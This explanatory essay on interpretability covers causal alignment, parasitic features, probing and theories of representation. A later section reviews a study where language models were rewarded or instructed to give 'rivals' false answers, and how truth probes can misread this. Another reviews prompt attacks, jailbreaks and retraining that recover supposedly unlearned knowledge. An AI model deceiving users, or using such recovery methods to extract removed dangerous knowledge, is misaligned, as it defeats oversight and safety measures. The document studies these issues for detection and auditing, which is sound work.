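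That experiment used Pythia-1B without adding any neurons. The alignment map was a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. Swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the verb form that the made-up rule required, more than with rotations alone. Qwen2-1.5B gave similar results. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations worked about as well as the more flexible map, so rotations may also find parasites in that model.

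### Carrying the one

The gender parasite is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would propose that gender controls the number of a verb. A parasite is more misleading when it resembles a variable we expect to find. Sutter and colleagues give an example from two-digit addition, where a natural algorithm includes a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If we replace the first sum's carry variable with the second's, the first answer should fall from 91 to 81.

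Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but a previous benchmark failed to align the carry variable using a rotation. A researcher might then reasonably try a more flexible map. The rotation with a two-coordinate linear map reached at least 96.6% accuracy at layer 20. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that the model represents the carry there.

Two further experiments suggest otherwise. In the first, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9, instead of 10, whenever the carry changed. Accuracy was again at least 96.6% for every number. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7 to the answer, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model's own carry was involved.

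In the second, they removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and ran the model on ordinary sums. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. Although the subspace could change the answer, the model added almost as accurately without it. This is good evidence but not proof, because later layers can sometimes compensate for the removal, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. The model may also represent the carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

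### The argument over interpretability illusions

An exchange in 2024 had raised a similar problem. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described "interpretability illusions" that also involve two directions. The first separates the inputs but is disconnected from the output. The second can change the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary across ordinary inputs. A swap along a direction between the two uses the first to activate the second, so the output changes as predicted, but by a route the model doesn't normally use.

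Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, correctly replied that a swap isn't necessarily misleading just because part of it lies in directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores Z in the first entry of a pair, and later layers use only the sum of the two entries. The first entry's direction, (1, 0), splits into (½, ½), which changes that sum, and (½, −½), which doesn't. The network still uses the first entry, even though part of its direction has no effect.

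Sutter and colleagues consider a feature parasitic when its separating and steering directions are causally unrelated in the model's normal operation. The directions need not be disconnected or dormant. The model may use the separating direction for some other purpose, and ordinary inputs may vary along the steering direction, as they do when subjects can be singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat Makelov's illusions as a special case.

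They admit this is difficult to define, but offer two signs of it. One is that the directions concern things that are unrelated in the training data, such as gender and verb number. The other is that moving along one direction leaves the other's effect unchanged. The first sign requires a judgement about what a competent model should connect. The judgement is easy for gender and number, but harder for a concept such as deception, which is related to many others.

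### More than one algorithm can fit

Alignments also may not be unique. Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux, Maniu and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. The construction with W = a AND b is an extreme case, because the same C1 network also passes the test for an algorithm that computes a XOR b directly.

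Several alignments can all be correct, since two algorithms can describe the same network at different levels of detail, as with Alpaca's price task. But two algorithms may also imply different behavior by the network in a new situation, and a high IIA for one doesn't rule out the other. Parasites can create extra alignments too, though even a unique alignment could be parasitic.

### Checks that catch memorised alignments

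Testing on new material is the most direct way to detect a map that works like a lookup table. The random Pythia models had aligned perfectly on new sentences, but those sentences contained names from the training set. Sutter and colleagues then used one set of names to train the map on the 410M model and another to test it. The non-linear map no longer aligned the random model with the algorithm. It still aligned the trained model perfectly, and a linear map aligned that model reasonably well. Changing the names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without requiring the map to be linear.

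This supports Geiger, Harding and Icard's proposal to allow almost any alignment but require good explanations to predict behaviour on new inputs. It also shows that the new inputs must be chosen carefully, because a new sentence with familiar names was not an adequate test.

The random model is a useful baseline because, without it, the trained model's perfect score on familiar names would have looked convincing. Researchers should use the same map for both models and train it equally on each, since a smaller map might fail on the random model only for lack of capacity.

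Testing on new examples and comparing with a random network are not enough to catch a parasitic map, which passes the test by manipulating a different variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested their maps on new examples, and in one experiment also on new words. Llama-3.1-8B had to judge whether a description such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" was positive or negative. The map made the subject's topic, food or entertainment, control the answer. Even with nouns and adjectives absent from the training set, swapping the topic made the target answer 37 times more probable relative to the other one. A random baseline probably wouldn't expose this, because a random network is unlikely to have a direction that reliably controls sentiment. It would fail the test and make the trained network's score look more meaningful.

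### Checks that catch parasites

The experiment with numbers other than 10 suggests a better control. We can keep the input side of the hypothesis, replace its effect with an absurd one, and train the same kind of map again. If the absurd version works equally well, the original score is little evidence that the network has the variable. This resembles a control task for a probe, but it changes the variable's effect instead of randomising its labels. The control needs no extra knowledge of the network, so there is little reason to omit it.

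Limiting the map also helps, but only partly. Rotations did not align the carry, while a slightly more flexible map produced a parasite. The theorem for rotations shows that even they offer no guarantee. A strict limit can also hide variables that the network stores in another format.

A successful swap shows that a subspace can control the output, but not that the network depends on it. Necessity tests, such as removing the carry subspace, check for that dependence. They produce false negatives when a network has redundant copies of a variable. They also can't be applied to the gender rule, because the model never follows that rule.

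Sutter and colleagues also plotted "intervention landscapes", which show how the output changes when randomly chosen inputs are moved to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. For the number of the subject, a real feature, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carry, inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, so the variable's supposed values and effects lay in different directions.

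This picture is informative, and it is easy to make when the subspace has two dimensions. The maps in the Pythia experiments swapped half of a layer's dimensions, which is too many to plot this way. Even a tidy picture doesn't completely rule out that a feature is a parasite, because the two directions in a parasite need not be at right angles.

### Where an imperfect alignment works

A middling IIA could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right for all inputs or exactly right for only some. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell these cases apart. They draw a graph in which each input is a point and connect two inputs if swaps between them match the algorithm in both directions. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

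One experiment used a version of GPT-2 small trained to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r each state whether two items are equal or different. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a location in layer 7 that seemed to represent the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. Among the inputs where this alignment worked, "p and q" was nearly always false. The answer is then simply r, so a state that tracks only r can be mistaken for one that represents the whole answer. The difference between these inputs and those where the alignment failed suggested that "p and q" was a missing variable. Applying the method again to that variable led to p, which recovered the rest of the algorithm.

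The method can help improve a partly successful hypothesis, but it can't detect a flawed map that succeeds on every swap. With the non-linear map on C1, swaps between all four inputs match, so the graph has a single group and no mismatches to investigate.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers can also apply metrics to systems whose workings they already know. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems, each with an agreed explanation and deliberately broken versions of that explanation. They tested more than thirty metrics, including measures of predictive accuracy, probing and causal intervention. Only causal metrics reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only if they also tested the parts of the system that an explanation leaves out.

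If certain variables don't matter according to an explanation, a researcher should change them and check that the output stays the same. IIA normally lacks this test. Méloux and colleagues included it in a new metric, the causal abstraction error, which averages the disagreement between the system and the explanation over many interventions. The metric passed every test on all ten systems and sometimes needed only 30 sampled interventions to give a stable result.

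The extra test would catch the gender parasite. The proposed rule doesn't use the map's second coordinate, v − u, but if we take a sentence about a man and set this coordinate to its value for "the men", the verb becomes plural although the gender hasn't changed. The test wouldn't catch the non-linear map on C1. The unused coordinate there is a, and changing it while holding the second coordinate fixed leaves the output at Z, as the algorithm predicts.

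The benchmark also does not test the effect of searching for an alignment. Méloux and colleagues constructed the correct alignment for each system by hand, whereas DAS searches for the alignment with the best score. A metric that gives a broken explanation a low score under a fixed alignment might still give it a high score after a search through millions of alignments. Testing for that would require running the search on the broken explanations too.

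## Which of several correlated quantities does a variable represent?

A variable that tracks Z also tracks quantities correlated with Z. A researcher can therefore show that a network contains and uses a variable, and still be wrong about what it represents. In the two-bit example, this can happen even with a perfect probe. Suppose every input in the probe's training data has b = 0. Then Z = a XOR b = a, so a probe trained to predict Z and a probe trained to predict a get the same labels and end up with the same weights. Testing them on new inputs with b = 0 doesn't show whether the variable represents Z or a, because the labels agree there too.

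The two quantities separate when b = 1, where Z is the opposite of a. What the probe does there depends on the state and not on the labels. Suppose the network stores (a, sZ), where the positive number s sets the size of the second entry. Researchers usually train linear probes with a penalty on large weights, and the cheapest solution gives each entry a weight in proportion to its size. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the probe's score is then

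$$a + s^2 Z$$

When b = 1, this equals s² + (1 − s²)a, so the score rises with a if s is below 1, rises with Z if s is above 1, and is constant if s is 1. The same labels can therefore produce a probe for a, for Z, or for neither, depending on s.

### Information and error

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to explain what mental states are about. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a state R carries the information that S if, given certain background conditions, R makes S certain and the background conditions alone do not:

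$$P(S \mid R) = 1, \qquad P(S) < 1$$

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, describe two difficulties with basing representation on this definition. First, hardly any two states in nature guarantee each other. Second, if R can represent S only when S is the case, nothing can misrepresent S. Dretske tried to allow for error by requiring certainty only during a learning period, but Artiga and Sebastián reply that the same difficulties reappear within that period.

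If we drop the requirement of certainty and say that a state represents whatever causes it, the state still can't be wrong, but for a different reason. Suppose a cow on a dark night sometimes triggers someone's "horse" state. We could say that the state means "horse" and the person was mistaken, or that it means "horse or cow on a dark night" and the person was right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to 1987, was that the state means "horse" if cows trigger it only because horses do, and horses would still trigger it if cows didn't.

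Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposed that a state represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever caused it this time. As Artiga and Sebastián set out the theory, state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if two inequalities hold for every alternative j:

$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j), \qquad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j)$$

If dogs trigger a brain state more reliably than wolves or fat cats do, the inequality on the left makes dogs its content, so the state misrepresents a fat cat that triggers it. The inequality on the right compares states. A state that responds to all mammals might respond to dogs more than to anything else, but it doesn't represent dogs because it is weaker evidence of a dog than the first state is.

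Artiga and Sebastián object that some states are wrong too often for the theory to work. The dronefly is harmless but looks like a honeybee. If a predator's "bee" state comes on for 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies, and droneflies make up 60% of these insects, the state is wrong 60% of the time it comes on. It still seems to be about bees, since otherwise we couldn't explain why the predator leaves harmless food alone. But the inequality on the left fails, because a bee is no more likely than a dronefly to trigger the state. Artiga and Sebastián add that the theory makes content depend on how common things are, so killing some bees could change what an animal's state means. This objection applies only to the inequality on the right, because the probability that a bee triggers the state doesn't depend on how many bees there are.

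Their other objection, which matters more for neural networks, is that a state usually correlates more strongly with its nearby causes than with distant ones. The strongest correlation may therefore be with "face-looking thing", or with activity earlier in the visual system, rather than with faces. In a language model, the nearby causes are the words of the prompt and the activations of earlier layers. By the data-processing inequality, no state can have more mutual information with a fact about the world than the prompt has. If we always chose the strongest correlation, we would rarely conclude that a language model represents anything beyond its text. This rule also gives no answer when two candidates tie, as a and Z do when b is always 0.

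Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that statistical theories allow for error, because if content requires only a positive correlation, a state can occur without the thing it represents. The harder problem is that a state positively correlated with one quantity is usually positively correlated with many others.

### What the state is for

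Other philosophers appeal to function. In Dretske's later theory, as Stich summarises it, a state represents F if it indicates F and has the function of indicating F. A state can fail to indicate what it should, just as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping.

Dretske's example was a bacterium with tiny internal magnets that steer it towards the oxygen-free water it needs. Feser (2010) explains that if the magnetic state has the function of indicating where that water is, it means "oxygen-free water is in this direction" even when a nearby bar magnet sends the bacterium the wrong way. But Dretske accepted that biological function is itself indeterminate. We could equally say that the state's function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. In that case the state is accurate even next to the bar magnet, and the bacterium goes the wrong way because the field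 no longer points towards oxygen-free water.

We can narrow the choice by looking at how the rest of the system responds. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The content of a call is the circumstance in which the listener's response would help it survive, so the first call is about leopards and the second is about eagles. In a network, the later layers correspond to the listener, and training corresponds to natural selection.

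Training is in some ways a better basis for function than evolution, because developers know the objective and can inspect the data. Harding notes, however, that modern language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people use them for tasks that none of those stages rewarded, so it isn't obvious which objective gives a state its function. Even with a clear objective, the training history can't single out a or Z as the state's function if b was 0 throughout the network's own training, because that training rewarded reading a exactly as much as reading Z.

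### Harding's three tests

Harding's criteria of Information, Use and Misrepresentation do not assume a particular philosophical theory. They concern a property Z, a stated task, and a measure of how well the network performs that task. Harding uses probes to define a test for each criterion.

To test **Information**, we train a probe for Z and check that its loss on held-out data is below some threshold. The other two tests alter the state h and observe the output. We can't directly see how the later layers interpret h, so Harding uses as proxies a set of successful probes that are also plausible models of what those layers do. Harding suggests linear probes that are no larger than necessary, but treats the choice as an open problem.

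To test **Use**, we change h to a new state h′ that makes every probe for Z less certain, while probes for every other property Y keep almost the same predictions:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(g_Z(h')) > \mathrm{Ent}(g_Z(h)), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(h')\big) \approx 0$$

If we remove information about a quantity Z from a model's state, the output should get worse in a way that fits Z. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. Removing information about number should move both towards 50%. A switch to 99% "was" would also make the output worse, but it would suggest that we had disturbed information about tense.

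To test **Misrepresentation**, we take an input on which the network fails, and move the probes' predictions towards the true label q:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,g_Z(h')\big) < \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,g_Z(h)\big)$$

The intervention must again leave other properties unchanged. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as unacceptable because it treats "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the state so that the probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as acceptable.

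The test for misrepresentation is the most distinctive of the three because it requires a mistake with a particular cause. A variable can still pass it for the wrong reason, since an intervention that only pushed BERT towards the answer "grammatical" would also correct BERT's mistake on this sentence. The requirement to leave other properties unchanged can be checked only for properties that someone has trained a probe to detect. Including sentences that become ungrammatical when a word is read as a noun would help, because the same kind of intervention should make BERT reject them.

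The tests also fail to distinguish two properties when they coincide. On inputs with b = 0, every probe for Z is also a probe for a, so no intervention can make the probe less certain about Z without changing its predictions about a. Harding suggests using inputs on which the properties differ, and accepts that when a researcher can't control for one of two correlated properties, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the state represents. This seems right if the later layers would treat the two properties alike on every possible input. If the researcher just hasn't looked for inputs that separate them, it is too early to conclude that what the state represents is indeterminate.

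### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. In a 2026 perspective in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for a representation into four kinds. For an internal variable H, a quantity of interest Z and another quantity Y, three of them are ratios:

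$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(Z;H)}{\mathrm{Ent}(Z)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(Z;H)}{\mathrm{Ent}(H)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(Y;H \mid Z)}{\mathrm{Ent}(H \mid Z)}$$

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about Z that H removes. Specificity is the share of H's variation that Z explains. Invariance is high if we learn little more about H from Y once we know Z. The last kind of evidence, functionality, is causal. It concerns whether later processes get their information about Z from H. For example, electrically stimulating neurons in the motion area MT changes the direction of motion that monkeys report.

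Sensitivity doesn't have to be perfect. People who are bad at identifying trees may often be wrong about which ones are beeches, but their mental states can still be about beeches. Specificity is useful because a full layer of a language model passes the sensitivity test for almost everything. If random 20-token prompts have about 340 bits of entropy and a layer identifies each prompt, its sensitivity to any yes-or-no property of the prompt is 1, but its specificity to that property is at most 1/340, or about 0.003. The same would be true of an untrained network, so specificity is more informative about single directions or small groups of neurons than about a whole layer.

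Pohl and colleagues illustrate the problem of correlated quantities with apples. If the red apples in an experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones don't, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. They recommend using apples that can be green when ripe, and measuring sensitivity to ripeness among apples of the same colour. In general, this is the conditional sensitivity:

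$$\frac{I(Z;H \mid Y)}{\mathrm{Ent}(Z \mid Y)}$$

In the two-bit example, suppose b is 1 in 10% of inputs, so a and Z agree in the other 90%. The table compares a variable that stores a with one that stores Z.

| Variable | Sensitivity to a | Sensitivity to Z | Sensitivity to Z with a held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Stores Z | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |

A variable unrelated to b still scores 0.53 for Z, but the score falls to 0 when a is held fixed. If b is always 0, Ent(Z | a) is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. The score should be undefined in this case, because the data contain no evidence about which quantity the variable stores.

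The measures can only rule out alternatives that experimenters have thought to include. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that if the experimenters had left colour out of the analysis, the response would have been mistaken for a representation of ripeness.

### Truth without labels

Truth is especially difficult to isolate because it correlates with many other properties. True statements are more often familiar and widely believed than false ones, and a helpful model is more likely to produce them. People who label statements for a probe can also make mistakes, so the probe may learn what people think is true.

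Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid human labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one answered "yes" and the other "no". It records the network's states for both, h⁺ and h⁻, and subtracts the average state of each group so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes". It then trains a probe p, without being told any correct answers, to minimise

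$$\big[p(h^+) - (1 - p(h^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(h^+),\, p(h^-)\}^2$$

The squared difference makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The other term stops the probe from settling on 50% for both. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method beat the models' own answers by 4 percentage points on average. It was attractive because it seemed to find truth using only the logical structure of truth.

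Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many other quantities have this structure. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe can output 1 for h⁺ and 0 for h⁻ if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. This probe computes an XOR of the property and the attached answer, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

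This proves only that such probes exist, and a linear probe can't always read an XOR. But Farquhar and colleagues found the problem in experiments too. When they added one of two arbitrary words to each question, the method often detected which word they had added. When the text included an opinion from a character called Alice, the method tended to find her opinion. The loss rewards any prominent feature that behaves consistently, and truth may not be the most prominent one.

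Training probes on labelled statements doesn't remove the difficulty. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both this method and such probes. The probes generalised badly, even to simple negations of the kinds of statement they were trained on. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) later offered the explanation that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with another that reverses under negation. The sentence "Paris is not in France" is false, but the claim without its "not" is true. In affirmative statements these two truth values are always the same, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell them apart. Adding negated statements to the training data separates them. If a is the truth of the sentence and b is the presence of "not", this is again the problem of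 training only on b = 0.

### Allies and rivals

A probe for truth is a natural candidate for detecting deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the probe's training data can make it score below chance on a model that has learned to deceive. Such a score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

In the experiments, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. Each trial also assigns a letter to each value, such as K for 1 and L for 0, and the model replies with one letter. The assignment changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't learn the answer by predicting a particular letter.

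This has the same structure as the two-bit example. Let a be the secret bit, and let b be 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival. The prescribed answer is then a XOR b. A probe trained only on allies receives the same labels whether we call the target "the truth" or "the prescribed answer". Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing".

The study measures probes by their ranking score, or AUROC: the share of pairs they rank correctly, with ties counted as half. Consider two rival trials, one with a secret bit of 1 and the other with a secret bit of 0. If the trial with the 1 gets the higher score, the probe has ranked the pair correctly for truth. It has also ranked the pair wrongly for the prescribed answer, because on rival trials the two labels are opposites. Every correct ranking for one label is an error for the other, so

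$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

The equation needs no assumption about the network, so Jayabahu's confirmation of it in 751 combinations of model setup and layer tests only the code. The equation implies that a "truth probe" that scores 0.006 on rivals is equally a "prescribed answer probe" that scores 0.994.

Jayabahu trained some models on the game with reinforcement learning and instructed others to deceive rivals. For each model, Jayabahu trained two probes to predict the secret bit from the final layer, one on trials with allies only and the other on trials with allies and trials with rivals. The table gives the probes' AUROCs on new trials with rivals.

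| Model | Rivals given a false answer | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

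A probe that ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round would rank nearly every pair correctly if we reversed its sign, so the 0.006 is evidence that the state still distinguished the two values of the bit. Truth is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so the mixed probe, which is linear, couldn't have computed it from those two features alone. The truth must have been linearly readable from the state in some other way.

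The last two rows of the table show that perfect aliasing doesn't always produce a low score. These models gave every rival the same value regardless of the secret bit, so they were wrong about half the time, but their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the truth. As in the (a, sZ) example, the labels don't determine which quantity a probe will track. In the deceptive Gemma models, the ally-trained probe still worked at layer 16 and began to fail at around layers 24 to 26 of 42. This may be because the coming answer takes up more of the state in later layers, but the study doesn't test this.

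### Training a new probe for each condition

Researchers often compare prompts or stages of training by fitting a new probe to each. Jayabahu found that the new probes can themselves create differences. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. One version was the reference, and Jayabahu tested each of the other 14 with the probe fitted to the reference and with a new probe fitted to that version. Jayabahu trained all the probes on allies only.

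The single fixed probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials across all versions of the instructions, while the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, the new probes' scores would suggest that some instructions made the model hide the truth. In the most extreme case, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from the ally data. New probes for two versions with almost the same rate of deception, 80.3% and 80.5%, scored 0.998 and 0.080.

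A fixed probe can also mislead. Jayabahu trained mixed probes on the ordinary game and applied them to a harder version in which the model had to work out the bit. On Gemma, their score fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the harder version reached 1.000. A fixed probe tests only whether one particular direction still works, so testing whether any direction works requires a new probe. Reporting both scores takes little extra work and keeps readers from mistaking one result for the other.

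### What the game leaves open

The most serious limit, as Jayabahu acknowledges, is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. To test this, Jayabahu used prompts that gave the lengths of two queues and defined the bit by comparing them. The mixed probe on an instructed Gemma model stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't reading a copy of a word in the prompt. However, none of the models deceived reliably on this version, so it doesn't reproduce the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000.

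The mixed probes also had about twice as much training data, roughly 700 examples against 350, which might explain some of their advantage. I doubt that it explains much, since the two labels would still be identical with more ally data, but Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal amounts.

The results also don't show that the models used the direction. In the deceptive Gemma model, adding the mixed probe's direction to the state made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. We can't tell from the study whether the ally-trained probes followed the prescribed answer or the answer the model gave, because these were the same in the most deceptive models. Other groups have reported scores of about 0.37 for deception probes, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused them.

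### Designs that separate the candidates

The remedy for perfect aliasing is to include examples on which the candidate labels differ. Researchers can check whether they have enough of them before training a probe. Suppose they ask a model the same questions under an honest and a deceptive instruction, and label each answer by the instruction. This label may stand for "told to lie" or for "gave a false answer". If the model answers falsely at rate d_honest under one instruction and d_deceptive under the other, the two labels agree on a share

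$$\gamma = \tfrac12\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

of the examples. Gemma, averaged over five wordings of the instructions, answered falsely 12.1% and 85.0% of the time, so the labels agreed on 86.5%. If a test needs at least 25 disagreements, it needs about 100 examples when the labels agree on 75%, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. A perfectly obedient model never provides any, however many examples the researchers collect. Jayabahu describes this as a screen and not a guarantee, since 25 disagreements may still be too few or too one-sided.

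When two quantities never differ in ordinary data, researchers can construct inputs on which they do. In the ally game, the secret bit and the letter that the game prescribed could be told apart only because the letters changed. This let Jayabahu train a separate probe for each, and in one Mistral model the probes scored 1.000 and 0.975 at the same layer. Neuroscientists similarly vary the number of dots in a picture while holding their density and total area fixed. But such inputs can be unusual, and a network may treat them differently from the inputs we care about.

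The most useful mismatches for claims about knowledge are cases where the model is wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes". The table shows three things that a probe might read.

| Situation | Correct answer | Model's own judgement | Answer it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest but mistaken | yes | no | no |
| Lying, and right about the facts | yes | yes | no |
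| Lying, but mistaken | yes | no | yes |

The ally game covers only cases where the model is right, because the prompt contains the bit. Even a perfect mixed probe therefore can't show whether a state represents the truth or the model's own judgement of it. Testing the probe on the model's honest mistakes would distinguish the two. If a model mistakenly says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a probe for truth should score the statement as false, while a probe for the model's judgement should score it as true.

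Neuroscientists use errors in a similar way. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys reported the orientation of images, some of which had no orientation. Even for those images, the activity of single neurons in the primary visual cortex predicted the monkeys' reports better than chance. The activity couldn't have been tracking the stimulus on those trials, so it must have been related to what the monkeys saw or decided.

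To use honest mistakes in a language model, researchers need evidence of its judgement that doesn't come from the probe. They can ask the question in several wordings, giving the model no incentive to deceive, and keep the cases in which it consistently gives the same wrong answer. This assumes that the model answers honestly when it has no reason not to, which is reasonable for a question about Obama's birthplace but much less so for one about whether the model would misbehave if nobody were watching.

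## Which criterion supports which safety claim about what a model knows?

Safety questions about what a model knows involve different claims, and good evidence for one claim can be useless for another. A developer who has trained a model to forget how to make a weapon wants to know whether the model still contains the instructions. An operator wants an alarm that goes off when a model lies to a user. An auditor may want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, or whether it denies a goal that it has.

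| Claim | What would support it | What is not enough | The dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks certain information | Nobody with a stated level of access and effort can recover it | A failed probe, or wrong answers | Missing information that an attacker can recover |
| A monitor can read a quantity in deployment | Decodability under deployment conditions, at the alarm's threshold | A high score on data like the training data | Missing the rare cases that matter |
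| The model acts on the quantity | Interventions that change the output as predicted, with controls for parasite features | Decodability | Tying a behaviour to the wrong variable, or to none |
| The model knows something and says otherwise | Evidence of the belief that doesn't come from the detector, and a statement that contradicts it | A truth probe or deception probe alone | Clearing a model that is hiding something |

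### Does the model lack the information?

Developers may claim that a model no longer has particular knowledge after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove that knowledge. Mutual information between a state and the truth of a sentence can't support this claim. The truth of a sentence is a function of the sentence, and an injective network gives each sentence a different state, so the state determines the truth whatever the model has learned. The claim is about the weights, and it means that they would not differ in a way someone could exploit if the fact had been different, for example if a country's capital had been Velm instead of Tarn.

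For safety, it is enough that no attacker with a stated level of access and effort can recover the fact. This is a claim about usable information, where the family of readers is the set of attackers. Zero mutual information between the weights and the fact would also be sufficient, but it isn't necessary, and nobody can measure it in a large model. A probe that recovers facts absent from its own training data refutes the usable-information claim. A failed probe rules out only one reader, as linear probes on code C1 showed.

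*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how information can survive in small networks whose outputs indicate which features an input contains. Further training suppresses the output for feature B but preserves the others. If B shares a direction with another feature, erasing that direction would damage both. Training can instead lower the bias of B's output, which keeps it small even when B is present. Moving the bias back towards its old value restores the output.

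Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes a test in which a small decoder, trained on the hidden states of each layer, is used to reconstruct content that unlearning was meant to remove. The decoder could still recover this content across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, and the methods worked mainly by making the later layers insensitive to it. Such a model can fail every multiple-choice question about content that a decoder can still extract.

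A decoder trained to write out what a model knows needs a control, because it may learn the facts itself instead of reading them from the model. The TOFU benchmark makes this control easy because its facts are about invented authors. The same decoder should recover none of these facts from a model that was never trained on them.

Attackers often don't need the hidden states to recover forgotten knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three model families and found that simple changes to the prompt could defeat some of the methods. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions, such as which country someone was born in, with multi-step questions, such as what the capital of that person's birth country is. For five methods, the multi-step questions recovered more of the forgotten knowledge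 in most of the models tested.

Failing to recover knowledge from a model may not show that the knowledge is gone. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), prompt attacks, jailbreaks, examples in the prompt and rounding the weights all failed to recover knowledge from one unlearned model, Yi-6B, but further training restored it. An auditor who had tried only the first four methods would have declared the knowledge gone. Recovery through retraining is ambiguous evidence if the training data includes the forgotten facts, since the same data would also teach them to a model that had never known them. Recovery after training on unrelated text would be much stronger evidence that the knowledge had survived.

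Since nobody can try every attack, a general sign that unlearned knowledge can be recovered would be useful. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) looks for one in how fragmented a model's internal states are after unlearning. Its measures distinguish methods that mainly change the output from one that distorts the internal states, even when the models' answers score the same. Different measures predicted the success of different attacks, but this result comes from only 26 or 27 runs, a small sample for choosing among several measures.

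The best evidence that a model lacks information about a fact comes from its training data. If nothing in the data depended on the fact, then by the data-processing inequality nothing in the weights does either. Developers can come close to this condition by filtering the data before training, although a capable model may deduce a missing fact from others that the filter left in. When the evidence is unclear, assuming the information is still there is safer, because a mistake would then lead to some unnecessary work.

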